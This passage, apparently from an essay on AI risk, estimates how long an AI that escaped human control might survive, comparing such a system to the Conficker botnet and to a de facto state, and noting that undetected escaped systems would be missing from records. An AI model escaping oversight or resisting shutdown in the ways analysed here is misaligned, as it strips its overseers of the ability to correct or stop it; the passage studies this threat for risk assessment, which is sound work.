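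Conficker, another piece of malicious software, shows that how long something survives can depend on how survival is defined. It began infecting computers in November 2008, and within months a group of companies and researchers had largely blocked its operators from using it. Hundreds of thousands of machines still carried it in 2015, so it survived for years if survival requires only a running copy, but for months if the software must also be able to do its job.

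Future records of escaped AIs may have the opposite bias from Florea's list, because they would leave out undetected systems, including the ones best at surviving. If investigators found several such systems at once that had been running for a year, estimates of p would have to rise sharply.

For now, the choice of reference class should depend on where the AI starts. A system with its own chips and a powerful government willing to protect it is more like a de facto state, and p could plausibly be above 0.5. A system running on stolen or rented servers is more like a botnet. For that case, a starting value of one third for p looks generous, because the agents METR assessed in early 2026 could not have withstood a determined effort by even one company to shut them down.
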